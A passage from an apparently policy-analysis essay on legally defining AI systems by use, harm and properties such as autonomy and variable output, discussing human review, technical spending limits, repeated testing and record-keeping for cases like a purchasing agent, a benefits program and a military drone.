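| Use and severity of possible harm | The law applies | Schuett proposes combining several elements, and Article 22 of the GDPR requires a significant effect; applying this to all software, whether or not it is AI, is an inference |
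| No real human review | People can obtain a review, and operators must be able to stop the system | Existing law, including the GDPR and the AI Act |
| Change after approval | New tests | Existing practice for medical devices; extending it to saved memories is an inference |
| Choice of its own means | Technical limits on what the system can do | Proposal by Reed and colleagues |
| Variable output | Repeated tests and more detailed records | Inference, using engineers' advice on testing and logging |

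Schuett lists the ability to make decisions without human involvement as one element that a legislature could combine with others. Weitzel would make such elements more specific. An employment law, for example, could refer to autonomy over dismissals instead of autonomy in general. He also recommends that legislators specify whether "learning" includes training before release or only changes afterwards. A law that requires re-testing would have to specify this anyway.

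The duty of human review can vary with the stakes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests requiring individual approval only for decisions that exceed a certain value or affect vulnerable people. For less important decisions, a person could monitor the system and step in when something looks wrong. The company might require a manager to approve only the agent's paper orders over $1,000, which would leave the manager fewer orders to read and more time for each. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), oversight under the AI Act includes watching for anomalies, resisting the tendency to trust the machine too much, and being able to override it. A manager could not do these things well with only two seconds per order.

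Reed and colleagues argue that when agents choose their own means, firms need technical restrictions to keep the agents within expected limits, not just a policy of reviewing decisions. For the purchasing agent, this might mean a card with a spending limit and a list of approved sellers. These restrictions work even if nobody can foresee how the agent will try to cut costs.

Variable output would mainly affect how often a firm has to repeat its tests. To rule out a failure rate above one in 1,000 on a single input, a firm needs about 3,000 runs without a failure if the agent's output varies, but only one if it doesn't.

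A firm could reduce this duty by making its agent deterministic, but it would remain subject to the law and to every other duty, which removes most of the problem of evasion. The firm could skip 2,999 redundant runs, and the regulator could replay the agent's decisions. The firm would have to use the same settings in testing and in operation. Otherwise, it could fix the seed for the inspector and turn random sampling back on afterwards.

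Firms should have to keep records for deterministic systems too, because investigators need the inputs and software version. If a system's output varies, the firm must also record details such as the seed and, for an agent, what each tool returned. A legal duty is better than leaving record-keeping to firms because, as Reed and colleagues point out, careful monitoring produces evidence a regulator can use against the firm, while minimal monitoring lets it claim ignorance.

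Under this design, the audit lottery would have few duties or none, depending on how serious a harm the legislature considers an unnecessary audit. If the law did apply, the most useful duty would be to record the seed so that an outsider could check that the draw was fair. The law would cover the benefits program because of its use, and anyone who received a debt notice could ask for a human review. The drone would need separate military rules that require human judgment about targets and limit where and for how long it can attack. The purchasing agent's duties would depend on whether it can spend $500 or $500,000. The chatbot could have light duties when it drafts replies about dripping taps and stricter ones when it drafts eviction notices, even if a clerk reads them.

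The main disadvantage is complexity. Weitzel warns that detailed definitions give developers more ways to avoid a law and are expensive for small firms, which can't always afford specialist lawyers. A company would have to assess the use and the possible harm, then up to four properties. Regulators could reduce the work by publishing examples, but disputes about severity would remain, especially for new uses with no record of harm.

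For such cases, Weitzel recommends that legislators decide whether they would rather have a definition that is too broad or one that is too narrow. He would define autonomous weapons broadly, because the greatest danger is that a developer designs a weapon to fall outside the rules. He would accept a narrow definition for telemarketing, because a few unwanted calls do less damage than thousands of dollars in compliance costs for every mobile app developer. A legislature could apply the same reasoning to the five cases, setting a low threshold for systems that can kill people or take away their income and a higher one for systems whose mistakes do little harm, such as ordering too much paper.
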